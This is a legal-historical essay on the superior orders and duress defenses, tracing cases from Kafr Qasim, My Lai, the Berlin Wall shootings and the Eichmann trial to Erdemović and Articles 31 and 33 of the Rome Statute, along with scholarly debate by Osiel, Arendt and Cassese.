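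Melinki told his officers to kill anyone who broke the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan and his men took returning villagers out of their vehicles, stood them in a row and shot them. Bilsky puts the number of dead at 49, and Bassok (2016), in *Missing in Action*, at 43.

The battalion was responsible for eight villages, and there was a massacre in only one. Several officers softened the order before passing it on. In Kafr Bara, a sergeant named Lampert repeated it to his men but then let a boy with his sheep and an old man with a wagon go home. In Jaljulia, Captain Levi encouraged his men to disobey. He testified that the order had seemed "OK and logical" in the briefing room but was hard to carry out once he saw the people it applied to. This suggests an ordinary officer could tell something was wrong with the order. But one judge dissented on this point and thought the other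 villages escaped because of better roads and more obedient residents.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sealed Court Transcripts of Kafr Qasim Massacre Trial Revealed after 66 Years* reports that a military court tried eleven men behind closed doors for nearly two years. The court convicted eight of them on 16 October 1958. The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevi, wrote that when an order is manifestly unlawful, its illegality should be as visible as a "black flag" flying over it. The illegality had to be more than a flaw that legal experts could find. It had to be of a kind "piercing the eye and revolting the heart," provided the eye was not blind nor the heart corrupt, so a soldier could not use his own callousness as a defense.

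The black flag test creates three categories of order. A soldier must obey a lawful order. If an order is unlawful but not manifestly so, he may obey it, and only the superior is responsible for the crime. If it is manifestly unlawful, he must refuse, and he is guilty if he carries it out. The hypothetical order to sink an empty fishing boat would probably fall in the second category. Insco (2003), in *Defense of Superior Orders Before Military Commissions*, gives the similar example of a gunner who shells a museum on orders, and expects a court to excuse him because the law on museums is less clear than the law on hospitals. Halevi's court seems to have meant the second category to be wide, since it described military discipline in the same judgment as requiring "total and unqualified obedience."

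Bassok points out that courts have used the phrase "manifestly unlawful" in two ways. It can mean that an order's illegality is obvious to a person of ordinary understanding, or that the order is morally repulsive, which is closer to Halevi's language about the eye and the heart. The two meanings usually cover the same orders, but Bassok gives the example of a major who tells his driver to exceed the speed limit by 10 miles per hour to get back for a routine activity. That order is obviously illegal but not morally repulsive.

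The opposite case, in which an order seems lawful but feels wrong, is more serious. From 2002 to 2005, Israeli soldiers could ask a Palestinian to walk up to a neighbor's house and tell a suspected terrorist inside to come out. Military lawyers and the attorney general had approved the practice, so a soldier who reasoned about legality would have concluded that it was lawful, but he might have felt otherwise when he saw the unarmed man approaching the house. Israel's Supreme Court eventually ruled the practice illegal. Bassok worries that soldiers learn from such legal approval to ignore the revulsion that stopped Lampert and Levi. But he concedes that revulsion is an unreliable guide. Soldiers have carried out many illegal killings without feeling it, and some legal killings do revolt them.

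The convicted men served much less than their sentences. Melinki had received 17 years and Dahan 15, according to *Kafr Qasim massacre* (2021), a reposted encyclopedia article. Bilsky writes that politicians intervened, the men received pardons, and the defense establishment later promoted them. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of murder and fined him a token 10 prutot for extending the curfew without authority. Melinki and Dahan's trial still established the manifest illegality test in Israeli military law, and the judges in the Eichmann case later quoted the black flag passage.

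### Calley and the man of ordinary sense

On 16 March 1968 an American platoon under Lieutenant William Calley entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai 4 and found only unarmed people who did not resist. His men gathered the villagers into groups. Calley and a private, Paul Meadlo, opened fire on 30 to 40 of them and then on a larger group whom Calley had ordered into an irrigation ditch. A court-martial convicted Calley of the premeditated murder of 22 people and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder (Quinn, 1973, *United States v William L. Calley, Jr*, lead opinion on appeal).

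Calley's main defense was that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone in the village. Medina denied it. The members of the court-martial, who acted as a jury, did not explain their verdict. They may have decided that Medina gave no such order, or that he gave it but it did not excuse Calley.

The judge at Calley's court-martial told the panel that an order to kill unresisting people in the custody of American troops would be illegal. The panel then had to decide whether Calley knew this, considering his rank, education, training and experience. If the prosecution had not proved that he knew, the panel had to decide whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was illegal in the same circumstances. They could convict him on either basis, but the prosecution had to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

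On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that this was too strict because it trapped soldiers of below-average ability, who could face death for disobeying an order in wartime and an equally serious punishment for obeying it. They wanted an order to excuse a soldier unless its illegality was plain to a person of "the commonest understanding." The phrase comes from an 1867 case in which a federal judge in California feared that soldiers who questioned their orders would turn the camp "into a debating school." A Tennessee court had approved the stricter wording in 1866, and it had been in the army's manual since 1917.

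The appeal court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Calley* by two votes to one in December 1973. Judge Quinn accepted that a soldier in combat cannot be expected to make "a refined legal judgment" on a point lawyers might dispute. But he thought an order to kill infants and unarmed civilians was so plainly illegal that the choice between "common" and "commonest" could not have changed the verdict. He added that Calley must be presumed to know he could not kill these people. Judge Duncan rejected that presumption. He also conceded that any objective test may be unfair to the soldier with "the slowest wit and quickest obedience," though he saw no sign that it had been unfair to Calley.

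Chief Judge Darden dissented in *United States v. Calley*, objecting that the army trains soldiers not to challenge their superiors and then punishes some of them for what amounts to negligence. He would have required the prosecution to prove both that almost every member of the armed forces would have recognized at once that the order was unlawful, and that this defendant should have recognized it, given his age, rank, intelligence, experience and training. Quinn replied that counting rank and experience would hold Calley to a higher standard than an ordinary person. This reply is not convincing, because the prosecution would have had to prove both points, so an officer's experience could not have justified a conviction if the order's illegality was unclear to others.

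Darden's concern for less capable soldiers is reasonable, but Calley was a poor example of one. He admitted knowing that prisoners had to be treated with respect, and that soldiers usually questioned villagers and then released or evacuated them. At the ditch, Private James Dursi refused to join in the shooting and another soldier, Robert Maples, refused to hand over his machine gun. Darden answered that faulty intelligence had led Calley to think everyone in the village was an enemy or a sympathizer. He wanted a rehearing, not an acquittal, because he thought only a properly instructed jury should decide what Calley ought to have understood.

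The majority's standard is still the American rule. Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), as quoted in War on the Rocks, makes obedience to orders a defense unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Because the rule covers actual knowledge, a soldier who knowingly carries out an illegal order cannot go free just because the illegality was not obvious to others, a problem Insco noticed in a test based on manifest illegality alone.

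As in Israel, the sentence was later reduced. The court-martial had sentenced Calley to hard labor for life in 1971. A general cut this to 20 years that August, according to *Calley v. Callaway*, and further reductions followed.

### The East German border guards

Calley knew that his army's normal practice was different, but East German border guards who shot people trying to escape to the West were following normal practice. Their superiors ordered them to prevent escapes, by killing if necessary, and rewarded those who did. A 1982 border law allowed guards to use firearms to stop certain serious crimes, and the authorities treated many escape attempts as such crimes.

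After reunification in 1990, German prosecutors charged East German border guards with homicide. In November 1992 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the convictions of two guards who had shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, as he climbed a ladder at the Berlin Wall in 1984. The judges first rejected the claim that the shooting was lawful when it happened. They drew on the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who had argued after the Nazi period that a law loses its force when it is intolerably unjust. They also reasoned that East Germany had accepted human rights treaties and that its border law, properly read, did not permit guards to kill an unarmed man for trying to leave.

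This made the shooting unlawful but did not show that the guards should have realized it was. East German law excused soldiers who obeyed orders unless the order manifestly violated criminal law or recognized rules of international law. The judges held that killing an unarmed fugitive with sustained fire was so terrible that it was obviously wrong, even to an indoctrinated person. Both guards received suspended sentences.

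The Federal Constitutional Court was more hesitant when it reviewed the border cases in 1996. It warned that a serious human rights violation does not in itself prove that an ordinary soldier could recognize that the act was a crime, particularly when his state had approved of it. It let the convictions stand because it accepted the trial courts' findings that the guards could recognize this.

One of the men in that case took it to the European Court of Human Rights. In 1972, aged 20, he had taken part in shooting Manfred Weylandt, who was trying to swim across the river Spree to West Berlin. He argued that he could not have foreseen that a court would treat this as a crime. In March 2001 the judges rejected his argument by 14 votes to three. They held that East Germany's own constitution and laws protected life, and that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly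 violated those principles and internationally recognized human rights. The dissenting judges thought this was too much to expect of a young conscript.

The dissenters had a point, because although a guard might well have felt that shooting a swimmer was wrong, almost everyone with authority over him said it was legal. The convictions are easier to defend if the test depends on moral revulsion than if it depends on an ordinary person's knowledge of the law. The light sentences suggest that the trial judges saw this difficulty too.

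### Osiel's case against the test

Mark Osiel, an American law professor, thinks the test lets soldiers obey too many criminal orders. In his article *Obeying Orders* (Osiel 1998), he explains that whether an order counts as manifestly illegal depends on its procedural irregularity, its moral gravity and the clarity of the law it breaks. These features often conflict. An order to commit a grave wrong may come through the proper channels, as the border guards' orders did, or may concern a new weapon on which the law is unsettled. Any order whose illegality is not immediately obvious to everyone falls into the middle class of orders, which soldiers may obey. Cook (2001), reviewing the book of the same name that Osiel developed from the article, summarizes his view that the standard is unclear and "far too permissive of illegal acts in war."

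Osiel would instead require soldiers to disobey every unlawful order, while excusing those who make a reasonable mistake. Insco's gunner would probably still go free. But a soldier who had enough time and information to realize an order was unlawful could no longer be excused because others might have missed it. Osiel thinks this would make soldiers pay closer attention to their situation. *The Superior Orders Defense*, a later article, argues that better rules for doubtful orders would also make soldiers less likely to obey obviously unlawful ones.

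Defenders of the test reply that soldiers need a clear rule. *Defending the Indefensible*, in the Australian army's journal, notes that hesitation in battle can get people killed and that no soldier can carry the treaties with him. Insco quotes an American officer who said the first person he would take to war was his lawyer. If senior officers need legal advice, a private can hardly be expected to decide close questions alone. A soldier who wrongly refuses a lawful order risks punishment, and under Osiel's rule he would run that risk more often unless the law also excused mistaken refusals.

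This reply is strong for orders given under fire but weaker for the curfew order, which Melinki gave at a briefing beforehand, and for the border guards' standing orders, which they had months to think about. The line is also less clear than its defenders suggest, because judges on the same court disagreed about how to word it.

Neither side shows that the wording of the defense changes what soldiers do. In *The Dilemma of the Superior Orders Defence*, Minow (2007) uses psychological studies of obedience and conformity to argue that ordinary soldiers are badly placed to prevent atrocities. She expects only limited benefits from restricting the defense, and puts more weight on eliminating bad orders and bringing legal analysis into platoon command. Osiel partly agrees, concluding, according to Cook, that preventing atrocities depends less on the threat of prosecution than on how armies organize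 soldiers before and during combat. Osiel's book also describes subordinates who avoided committing war crimes by asking their superiors to clarify an unclear order.

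## The Eichmann trial and the argument that an official was only a cog, 1961 to 1963

Unlike the soldiers at Kafr Qasim and My Lai, who could see the people they shot, Adolf Eichmann worked mostly from a desk in Berlin. He ran the section of the SS police headquarters that organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Israeli agents abducted him from Argentina in May 1960. According to the International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*, the District Court of Jerusalem convicted him on all 15 counts, the Supreme Court rejected his appeal, and Israel hanged him on 31 May 1962.

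Eichmann's main defense was superior orders. He and his lawyer, Robert Servatius, also argued more broadly that he had been only a cog in a machine that other people had built and controlled.

### What the cog argument claims

Hitler, not Eichmann, decided to kill the Jews of Europe. Eichmann was a lieutenant colonel, several grades below any minister, and he did not shoot the victims or operate the gas chambers. If he had resigned, the SS would have appointed another officer, and the same trains would have gone to the same camps. On this view, people are guilty of an outcome only if their choices determine it, and Eichmann's choice determined only which officer signed the papers.

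The cog argument goes further than an ordinary plea of superior orders, because the official need not have thought the orders lawful or feared punishment. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, accepted much of it as a description of how governments work. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (2023), she observes that every bureaucracy rests on the assumption that it can replace any of its members without changing the system. She thought Hitler was correct when he called himself the only irreplaceable man in Germany.

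### How the Israeli courts answered

Under Israel's ordinary criminal code, an order was a defense unless it was manifestly unlawful. Eichmann was tried under the Nazis and Nazi Collaborators (Punishment) Law of 1950, and Section 8 of that law removed this defense for Nazi crimes, along with constraint and necessity. This made it stricter than the Allied law of 1945, under which judges had still accepted that a real threat to life could excuse a defendant. Section 11 let a court give a lighter sentence because of such pressures if the defendant had also done his best to reduce the harm, but the minimum for the gravest crimes was ten years.

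The District Court of Jerusalem's *Judgment* (1961) held that the ordinary defense of superior orders would not have helped Eichmann either. The three judges, including Benjamin Halevi, who had presided over the Kafr Qasim trial, applied the black flag standard from that case. Eichmann had also testified that he realized at the time that the extermination was "something illegal, something terrible."

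Eichmann could not escape guilt by pointing out that other people did the killing. The judges compared the extermination to a forgery in which two people each forge part of a document and both are guilty of the whole. Anyone who knew of the plan and worked to advance it was a principal offender, even if he worked on only one part. But the judges thought a person had to contribute to the plan, and that knowing about it or agreeing with it was not enough. They hesitated to accept, as a general rule, the prosecution's proposal that each member of a conspiracy should be guilty of everything the others did.

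The judges also denied that working in an office far from the camps made Eichmann less guilty. In a crime involving so many people, they wrote, "the degree of responsibility increases as we draw further away" from the person who kills with his own hands and toward the higher ranks of command. Distance mattered because in the SS it usually came with authority over more people and more deaths. A railway clerk who typed the timetables was as far from the killing as Eichmann, but she was not more responsible than a guard at the gas chamber door. At sentencing the judges made a more modest comparison, holding that Eichmann's responsibility for each trainload was "not one iota less" than that of the person who pushed the victims into the gas chambers (*Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, 1961).

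Much of the judges' reasoning concerned whether Eichmann had really been a cog. They noted that everyone in the Nazi hierarchy except Hitler both received and gave orders, and that an order became more detailed as it passed down, so an officer in the middle had much to decide. In September 1941 Eichmann advised shooting thousands of Jews from Belgrade. A Foreign Ministry official who dealt with him said he invariably refused requests to exempt individuals from deportation. His superior, Heinrich Müller, said that with fifty Eichmanns Germany would automatically have won the war.

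The clearest example comes from Hungary in July 1944, after Hitler had agreed to let some Jews emigrate. The Supreme Court's *Judgment* (Olshan, Agranat, Silberg and colleagues, 1962) describes how Eichmann tried to thwart this decision by asking Berlin to tighten the wording so that nobody could go to Palestine, and by planning to deport the Jews concerned suddenly, before officials had finished arranging their emigration. Eichmann was not acting out of obedience, because his head of state had approved the concession he was undermining. The judges added that nobody would have punished him for letting these people go, so he could not plead necessity either. The IG Farben tribunal had reasoned similarly about the managers who asked for prisoners.

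The Supreme Court judges went too far when they wrote that Eichmann had received no orders from above at all. In the same paragraph they acknowledged that the Final Solution was Hitler's idea. The District Court found that Eichmann's superiors decided matters of principle and that he had wide discretion over how to carry out their decisions. That account is more believable, and it was enough to convict him.

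Eichmann's defense failed because of these findings, but they do not settle how a court should judge an official who did only what he was told. At sentencing, the District Court judges said that even if Eichmann had obeyed blindly, he would have deserved the maximum penalty for taking part in such crimes over years. The Supreme Court judges answered a related claim, that the acts belonged to the German state alone, by comparing Eichmann to a person who commits an offense in the interests of a corporation he represents and cannot hide behind its collective responsibility.

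### Arendt's question

Arendt's fuller answer applies even to an official who really was a cog. She argued that a court tries a person, not a system. If the defendant says he was a cog, the judges can ask why he became one, or continued to be one "under such circumstances." The system may count as a mitigating circumstance, as poverty sometimes does for a thief, but it does not excuse the defendant.

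Arendt also objected to the word "obedience." She thought that children obey, but that an adult who carries out a policy supports it, and that no leader can accomplish anything without such support. Her 1963 book on the trial ends with an imagined address to Eichmann, excerpted on the page *Eichmann in Jerusalem & Responsibility and Judgement*. In it she grants that misfortune may have made him an instrument of mass murder, but tells him that "in politics obedience and support are the same."

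This is too sweeping as a test of guilt. A conscript who complies under threat gives a different kind of support from a volunteer, and a baker who pays his taxes also supports the state in some sense. Arendt made an exception for slaves. She also accepted that people who withdrew from public life could plead powerlessness when others called them irresponsible. But her question works better when combined with the District Court's requirement that the person knowingly contributed to the crime. Her question also assumes that the person could have left, which needs evidence.

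None of this depends on Arendt's portrait of Eichmann, which caused far more anger. Open Culture's *Hannah Arendt on "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship"* (2026) quotes an account of the controversy that says she suspected he was a "clown" rather than a "monster." She saw him as a thoughtless careerist with no deep hatred of Jews, but the District Court had found that he wholeheartedly believed the Jews were enemies whom Germany had to destroy.

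Much of the evidence against Arendt's portrait of Eichmann comes from conversations that Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS man, recorded with him in Argentina in 1957. The District Court judges had some extracts. In one, which Eichmann's lawyer submitted, he said that he had always worked "one hundred per cent" and had not been lukewarm when giving orders. In another, he said it was "marvellous" how well the first transports from Holland had gone.

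The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied far more of this material for *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011). She argues that the dull bureaucrat in the courtroom was a role Eichmann had prepared, and that it fooled Arendt. In Argentina he had said that he was an idealist who thought for himself and did not merely take orders. He had also said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted.

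Eichmann had an audience in Argentina too, and talking to old Nazis gave him a motive to exaggerate his own importance. But Sassen's circle hoped to hear that the extermination was largely an invention, and Eichmann insisted that it had happened, so he was not simply telling them what they wanted to hear. The historian Christopher Browning thinks that Arendt's description fits many of the perpetrators but not Eichmann.

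If Stangneth is right, Eichmann was not a cog, so his case is a poor test of the cog argument. Arendt's question would still be worth asking an official who was one.

### Being replaceable

The claim that somebody else would have done the job doesn't depend on Eichmann's character, since the SS could have replaced him whether he was a fanatic or a clerk. Courts judge what a defendant did, so Eichmann would not be innocent even if ten other officers had been able and willing to take his post. If that excused him, each of them would have had the same excuse once he took over, and an organization could make its crimes blameless by keeping a list of substitutes. A man who takes an unlocked bicycle is a thief even if someone else would have taken it within the hour.

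The argument also requires the official to look at his own conduct as an outsider would. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense* (2016) describes Eichmann as viewing his deeds from "theoretical heights where his own existence is meaningless." An official given a deportation order to sign can predict what his successor would do, but he still has to decide whether to sign it.

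It is often doubtful that a replacement would have acted the same way. Müller evidently did not think he had fifty Eichmanns. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes a German battalion commander who in October 1941 ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. One complied immediately and another reportedly refused. The third tried to ignore the order, but when it came in writing he told his first sergeant to carry out the shootings and retreated to his office. A German court later tried him and the sergeant for murder.

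Being replaceable also weakens a plea of coercion, because an organization that can easily replace a man has little reason to force him to stay, unless it wants to frighten the others. The Supreme Court judges thought Eichmann's superiors would gladly have dismissed him at the first sign of reluctance, because they had plenty of enthusiasts. If the judges were right, the deportations would probably have continued without him, but he could also have left.

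Whether someone was replaceable can still matter in other ways. If the charge is failing to prevent a crime, a person who had no power to prevent it has a good defense. This may be the sounder part of the judge advocate's advice about Joachim Drosihn in the Zyklon B trial. Replaceability also affects how much good a resignation would do. If the only objection to an act is the harm it might add, a person who adds no harm has a better defense than Eichmann had. But people who are replaceable individually may not be replaceable as a group, and Arendt thought that a dictatorship would be in serious trouble if enough of them withdrew their support.

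A more sympathetic official might say that he stayed because his successor would have been worse. Many German civil servants had used this argument, and Arendt replied that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. The Nazis had introduced their anti-Jewish measures gradually, and officials had accepted each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse. Arendt's warning is strong, but some officials who stayed may still have saved people. They would need to point to what they had done. The District Court found only two occasions when Eichmann had helped Jews, both as favors to an uncle.

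### Whether refusing was dangerous

An official who would have been killed for leaving has an obvious answer to Arendt's question. Many people assume that a German soldier who refused to execute a prisoner would have been shot, and that, as HistoryNet describes this view, "two people would end up dead rather than one." German lawyers call this plea *Befehlsnotstand*, roughly "necessity created by an order." The defendant claims that he carried out a criminal order because refusing would have endangered his life or body. Defendants used it with some success in West German trials in the 1950s and 1960s.

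The District Court judges had evidence that the SS had released men from the killing squads when they proved incapable of murder. They did not examine the possibility of release in depth, because they found that Eichmann had never wanted to leave his post. On appeal, Servatius asked to call a lecturer from Göttingen to testify that Eichmann could not have obtained his release. The Supreme Court refused, because Servatius had objected at the trial when the prosecution wanted to use the same man to prove the opposite.

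The Supreme Court judges relied partly on a speech that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, gave at Posen in 1943. Himmler said a man who felt unable to carry out an order should say so and ask to be released, and that his commander might let him resign. But he also said the commander would probably repeat the order in most cases, so the speech is weaker evidence that a man could choose freely than the judges suggested.

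The criminologist Herbert Jäger, in *Verbrechen unter totalitärer Herrschaft* ("Crimes under totalitarian rule"), found no proven case in which a man was killed or suffered serious physical harm for refusing to take part in the killings. Daniel Goldhagen, then at Harvard, examined hundreds of cases from war crimes trials, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS*. Defendants claimed in only 14 of them that refusal had led to a specific punishment, which was death in nine cases, a concentration camp in four and a penal unit in one. No court upheld any of these claims.

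By 1995, David Kitterman, a historian at Northern Arizona University, had found 135 cases in which a man or a group refused to shoot Jews, captured soldiers, partisans or hostages. He told a conference that year that no one in these cases had been killed for refusing, according to Deseret News' *Not All Died for Trying to Protect Jews*.

The searches could have missed a man whose commander shot him on the spot, since the killing might have left no record. But defense lawyers had a strong reason to find such a man, and they could not produce one. Goldhagen also found that the captured files of the SS and police courts contained no case of anyone being sent to a concentration camp for refusing to kill Jews. The SS therefore probably did not regularly kill people for refusing, though an isolated case could have escaped notice.

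Refusal still carried risk. Klaus Hornig, an officer and devout Catholic, refused in November 1941 to carry out the execution of 780 Soviet prisoners of war. He cited section 47, the German rule against knowingly carrying out criminal orders, and taught his men that they could refuse too. The authorities stripped him of his rank and imprisoned him, and he ended the war in a concentration camp. Orders for his execution were on their way when the camp was liberated, according to Deseret News. But the charges against him included inciting mutiny and hostility to the SS as well as refusing the order. His case suggests that open protest was much more dangerous than quietly asking for other work.

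The research also measures how dangerous it really was to refuse, but a defendant may have honestly believed in a danger that did not exist. Kitterman said that German military courts had passed about 50,000 death sentences, some for offenses as minor as stealing mail. A soldier who knew this could reasonably have feared execution if he refused. Goldhagen replies that the men in the killing units knew they could transfer out. This is a good answer about men who took part in shootings month after month, but it is less convincing about a soldier who received such an order once and had no time to find out what would happen if he refused.

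## From the Yugoslavia tribunal to the Rome Statute, 1993 to 2026

The United Nations Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 and a similar tribunal for Rwanda in 1994. By then most national courts excused soldiers who followed orders that were not manifestly unlawful, but both tribunals' statutes returned to the Nuremberg rule that an order could at most reduce the punishment. According to *Obeying Restraints* (2011), an article on military defendants in the *Canadian Yearbook of International Law*, the United States still had reservations about such an absolute rule, and one could reasonably argue that it went further than earlier cases.

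The statutes did not mention threats, so the judges had to decide whether a soldier could plead duress after killing innocent people. The question arose in the case of a private who had helped to shoot about 1,200 people.

### Dražen Erdemović at the Branjevo farm

Dražen Erdemović was a Bosnian Croat who served reluctantly in three armies during the Bosnian war. He said he joined the Bosnian Serb army to feed his family and chose a sabotage unit because it blew up artillery and did not have to kill people. The ICTY's *Sentencing Judgement* (1998) describes him as a "mere footsoldier" with no commitment to any side.

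On 16 July 1995, five days after Bosnian Serb troops entered Srebrenica, superiors sent Dražen Erdemović, who was 23, and seven others to a farm near the village of Pilica without telling them why. There they learned that buses would bring Muslim men and boys who had surrendered, and that their orders were to shoot the prisoners. Erdemović testified that he refused, and that the commander there, Brano Gojković, told him to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. He had recently seen another commander order a man's death for disobedience, and he also feared for his wife and their baby son.

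Erdemović took part in the shooting, which lasted from ten in the morning until about three in the afternoon. He thought he had killed about seventy people. He tried to save a man who said he had helped Serbs in Srebrenica, but Gojković wanted no witnesses. A lieutenant colonel then ordered the unit to shoot about 500 more men held in a public building in Pilica. This time three comrades supported Erdemović when he refused, and he did not have to take part. Other soldiers killed the men.

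Erdemović confessed before any investigator suspected him. In May 1996 he pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, but said he would have been killed along with the victims if he had refused. The trial judges sentenced him to ten years. They did not accept the threat even as a mitigating factor, because his own testimony was the only evidence of it.

When Erdemović appealed, the judges raised a problem that neither side had mentioned. A guilty plea is contradictory if the accused also describes facts that amount to a defense, and a court should then hold a trial. The judges therefore had to decide whether duress could be a full defense to killing innocent people. In October 1997 they held by three votes to two that it could not (ICTY, *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, 1997).

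### The argument over duress

ICTY judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah explained their votes in a joint opinion. They first surveyed national laws and found no consistent rule on duress. Countries in the continental European tradition generally allow it as a defense to any crime, while England and most countries that inherited its law exclude murder. English judges had long held that a man should die himself rather than kill an innocent person.

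With no settled rule to apply, McDonald and Vohrah considered what each possible rule would do in practice. They quoted an English judge who feared that a general defense of duress would be "a charter for terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers," since a violent leader could make his followers immune by threatening them. They thought the danger was greater in war, where commanders often threaten reluctant soldiers and the crimes are larger. They also expected more courage from soldiers than from civilians, because soldiers accept the risk of death as part of the job.

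They rejected an exception for cases in which the victims would have died anyway. They reasoned that an ordinary person would give in to a threat against his child even if refusing would save the victims, so the exception would excuse some people and condemn others who had acted just as understandably. They preferred a rule with no exceptions and thought lighter sentences could address hard cases. They wrote that in a suitable case the judges might impose no punishment at all.

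Antonio Cassese, who presided over the appeal, dissented. In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), he argued that if international law has a general rule that duress is a defense, and nobody can find an exception for killing, then the rule applies to killing too. He listed four conditions for the defense: the accused faced an immediate threat of severe harm to life or limb, had no adequate way to escape it, committed a crime that was not out of proportion to the threat, and had not voluntarily put himself in that position.

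A person who kills to save his own life will rarely, if ever, meet the proportionality condition, because a court cannot say that one death is a lesser evil than another. But Cassese thought the condition could be met if the victims were certain to die whatever the accused did. He imagined a van driver who discovers that he has brought prisoners to an execution. The killers order him to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed himself. If he refuses, he dies and the prisoners are killed anyway. In Cassese's view, the law should not "require mankind to perform acts of martyrdom."

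Cassese's argument resembles the claim that somebody else would have done the job, which did not help Eichmann, but it is narrower. For Cassese, the fact that others would have killed the victims matters only once the accused has refused and faces death, because it then affects whether his own death would achieve anything.

Cassese's answer on sentencing is also persuasive. However short the sentence, a conviction means that the accused should have acted differently. McDonald and Vohrah did not really believe that Erdemović should have let himself be shot, since they wrote that the law "does not 'expect'" such heroism. It is hard to see how prison could deter a man who expects to be dead within a minute. The commander who makes the threat remains guilty whether or not the soldier has a defense.

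One advantage of the majority's rule, which its supporters could have stressed more, is that it makes false claims of duress less useful. Cassese relied on German courts that had acquitted men of wartime killings because of duress, including nearly all of 19 policemen who had helped to shoot 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto. But he admitted that he had doubts about the facts in most of these cases. Those doubts were justified, since researchers have found no proven case of a German who was killed for refusing to take part in such shootings. A court could deal with this by demanding good evidence of the threat, as Cassese proposed. He wanted Erdemović to stand trial rather than be acquitted outright, and the judges would also ask whether Erdemović had known that his unit committed crimes when he joined it or had stayed after finding out.

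The trial never happened, because the appeal judges sent the case back for a different reason. Four of the five thought Erdemović had not understood his guilty plea. Nobody had explained to him that a crime against humanity was more serious than a war crime, and his lawyer wrongly believed that killing civilians in this way could not be a war crime. In January 1998 he pleaded guilty to the war crime instead, and the prosecutors dropped the charge of a crime against humanity.

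The prosecutors now accepted that Erdemović had acted under threat of death. The new judges agreed that the risk was real and that he "had to kill or be killed." They also noted that he had sometimes managed to refuse, as he had over the second massacre. They sentenced him to five years, two fewer than both sides had recommended. His confession, remorse, age and help to investigators also counted in his favor, so it is impossible to say how much the threat reduced the sentence. Neither side appealed, and he went to Norway in August 1998 to serve it, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*.

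By then governments had chosen a rule closer to Cassese's for the new International Criminal Court. Article 31 of the Rome Statute, which they adopted in July 1998, allows duress as a defense even to killing, but only if the accused did not intend a greater harm than the one he sought to avoid. Judges will therefore have to decide the question of proportion that McDonald and Vohrah wanted to avoid.

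### What Article 33 requires

Governments found it harder to agree on superior orders. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign ministry, describes two camps. One favored absolute liability because it thought duress and mistake already covered everyone who deserved an excuse. The other, led by the United States, wanted conditional liability so that soldiers given an order of unclear legality would not have to choose between disobeying it and risking prosecution. Langmack thinks these governments were mainly concerned about their own troops.

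Under Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, as reproduced by Public.Law, acting on the order of a government or superior "shall not relieve that person of criminal responsibility unless" the accused meets three conditions. Early drafts instead made orders a defense unless certain facts ruled it out. Garraway writes for the Lieber Institute that delegates resisted this and reversed the default.

The accused must first have had a legal duty to obey the government or superior who gave the order. The text requires only a general duty to obey that superior, which a soldier has even if one particular order turns out to be illegal. The condition can therefore be met even if, as supporters of absolute liability had argued, an order to commit an international crime can never create a duty to obey. Someone who merely did what an influential person suggested does not meet it.

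The accused must also not have known that the order was unlawful. This condition depends on what he actually knew, so a careless soldier can meet it, and on its wording, so may one who only suspected that the order was unlawful. The remaining condition, that the order was not manifestly unlawful, is stricter because the accused cannot meet it by showing that he did not know the order was unlawful.

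He has to meet all three conditions. The sailor who sinks the empty fishing boat would probably go free, because he has to obey his captain, he honestly thinks the order is legal, and the order would not alarm an ordinary sailor. If he knew from studying the law of war that the boat was protected, he would be guilty, even though most of his shipmates would have seen nothing wrong with the order.

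The superior may be "military or civilian." An official who takes orders from a minister can therefore use the article, at least if the law obliges him to obey. It is much less clear that an employment contract creates such an obligation.

The second paragraph says that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are manifestly unlawful. Defendants cannot argue that their particular order was an exception, so the court in effect applies absolute liability for these crimes. This was the concession to the governments that had wanted no defense at all. The defense can still apply to war crimes and, in theory, to aggression, which the paragraph does not mention. But *Obeying Restraints* points out that only people in a position to control or direct a state's policy can commit aggression, and they will seldom have much use for the defense.

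Unlike the Nuremberg Charter, Article 33 does not mention mitigation. *Obeying Restraints* argues that judges should still consider an order in sentencing, even if it fails as a full defense. That seems sensible for a soldier who narrowly fails the test. Otherwise, a rule that some governments wanted to protect soldiers would leave him worse off than a defendant at Nuremberg.

### Departure from custom or fair compromise

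Article 33 drew criticism as soon as governments adopted it. Its best-known critic, Paola Gaeta, argued in 1999 that orders are never a defense to an international crime under customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. *Obeying Restraints* quotes her conclusion that the article "departs from customary international law without any well-grounded motivation."

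Gaeta could cite an unbroken line of international texts, from the Nuremberg Charter to the Yugoslavia and Rwanda statutes. National courts had mostly used the conditional approach, but she thought their practice could be distinguished from the international rule. Cassese largely agreed with her in his later textbook, though he thought a mistake of law might excuse a soldier when the law was obscure or highly controversial. Yoram Dinstein also defended the strict rule until his death.

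Garraway defends Article 33 as a compromise that reflects earlier cases. He traces its conditions to the *Llandovery Castle* judgment of 1921 and notes that the judges in the Hostages case returned to a similar test despite the strict wording of 1945. Some negotiators at Rome had argued that the crimes the court would try were so grave that nobody could need the defense. Garraway accepts this for genocide and crimes against humanity. But the court can also try a junior soldier for a single war crime, and national courts that adopt the statute's rules are even more likely to do so.

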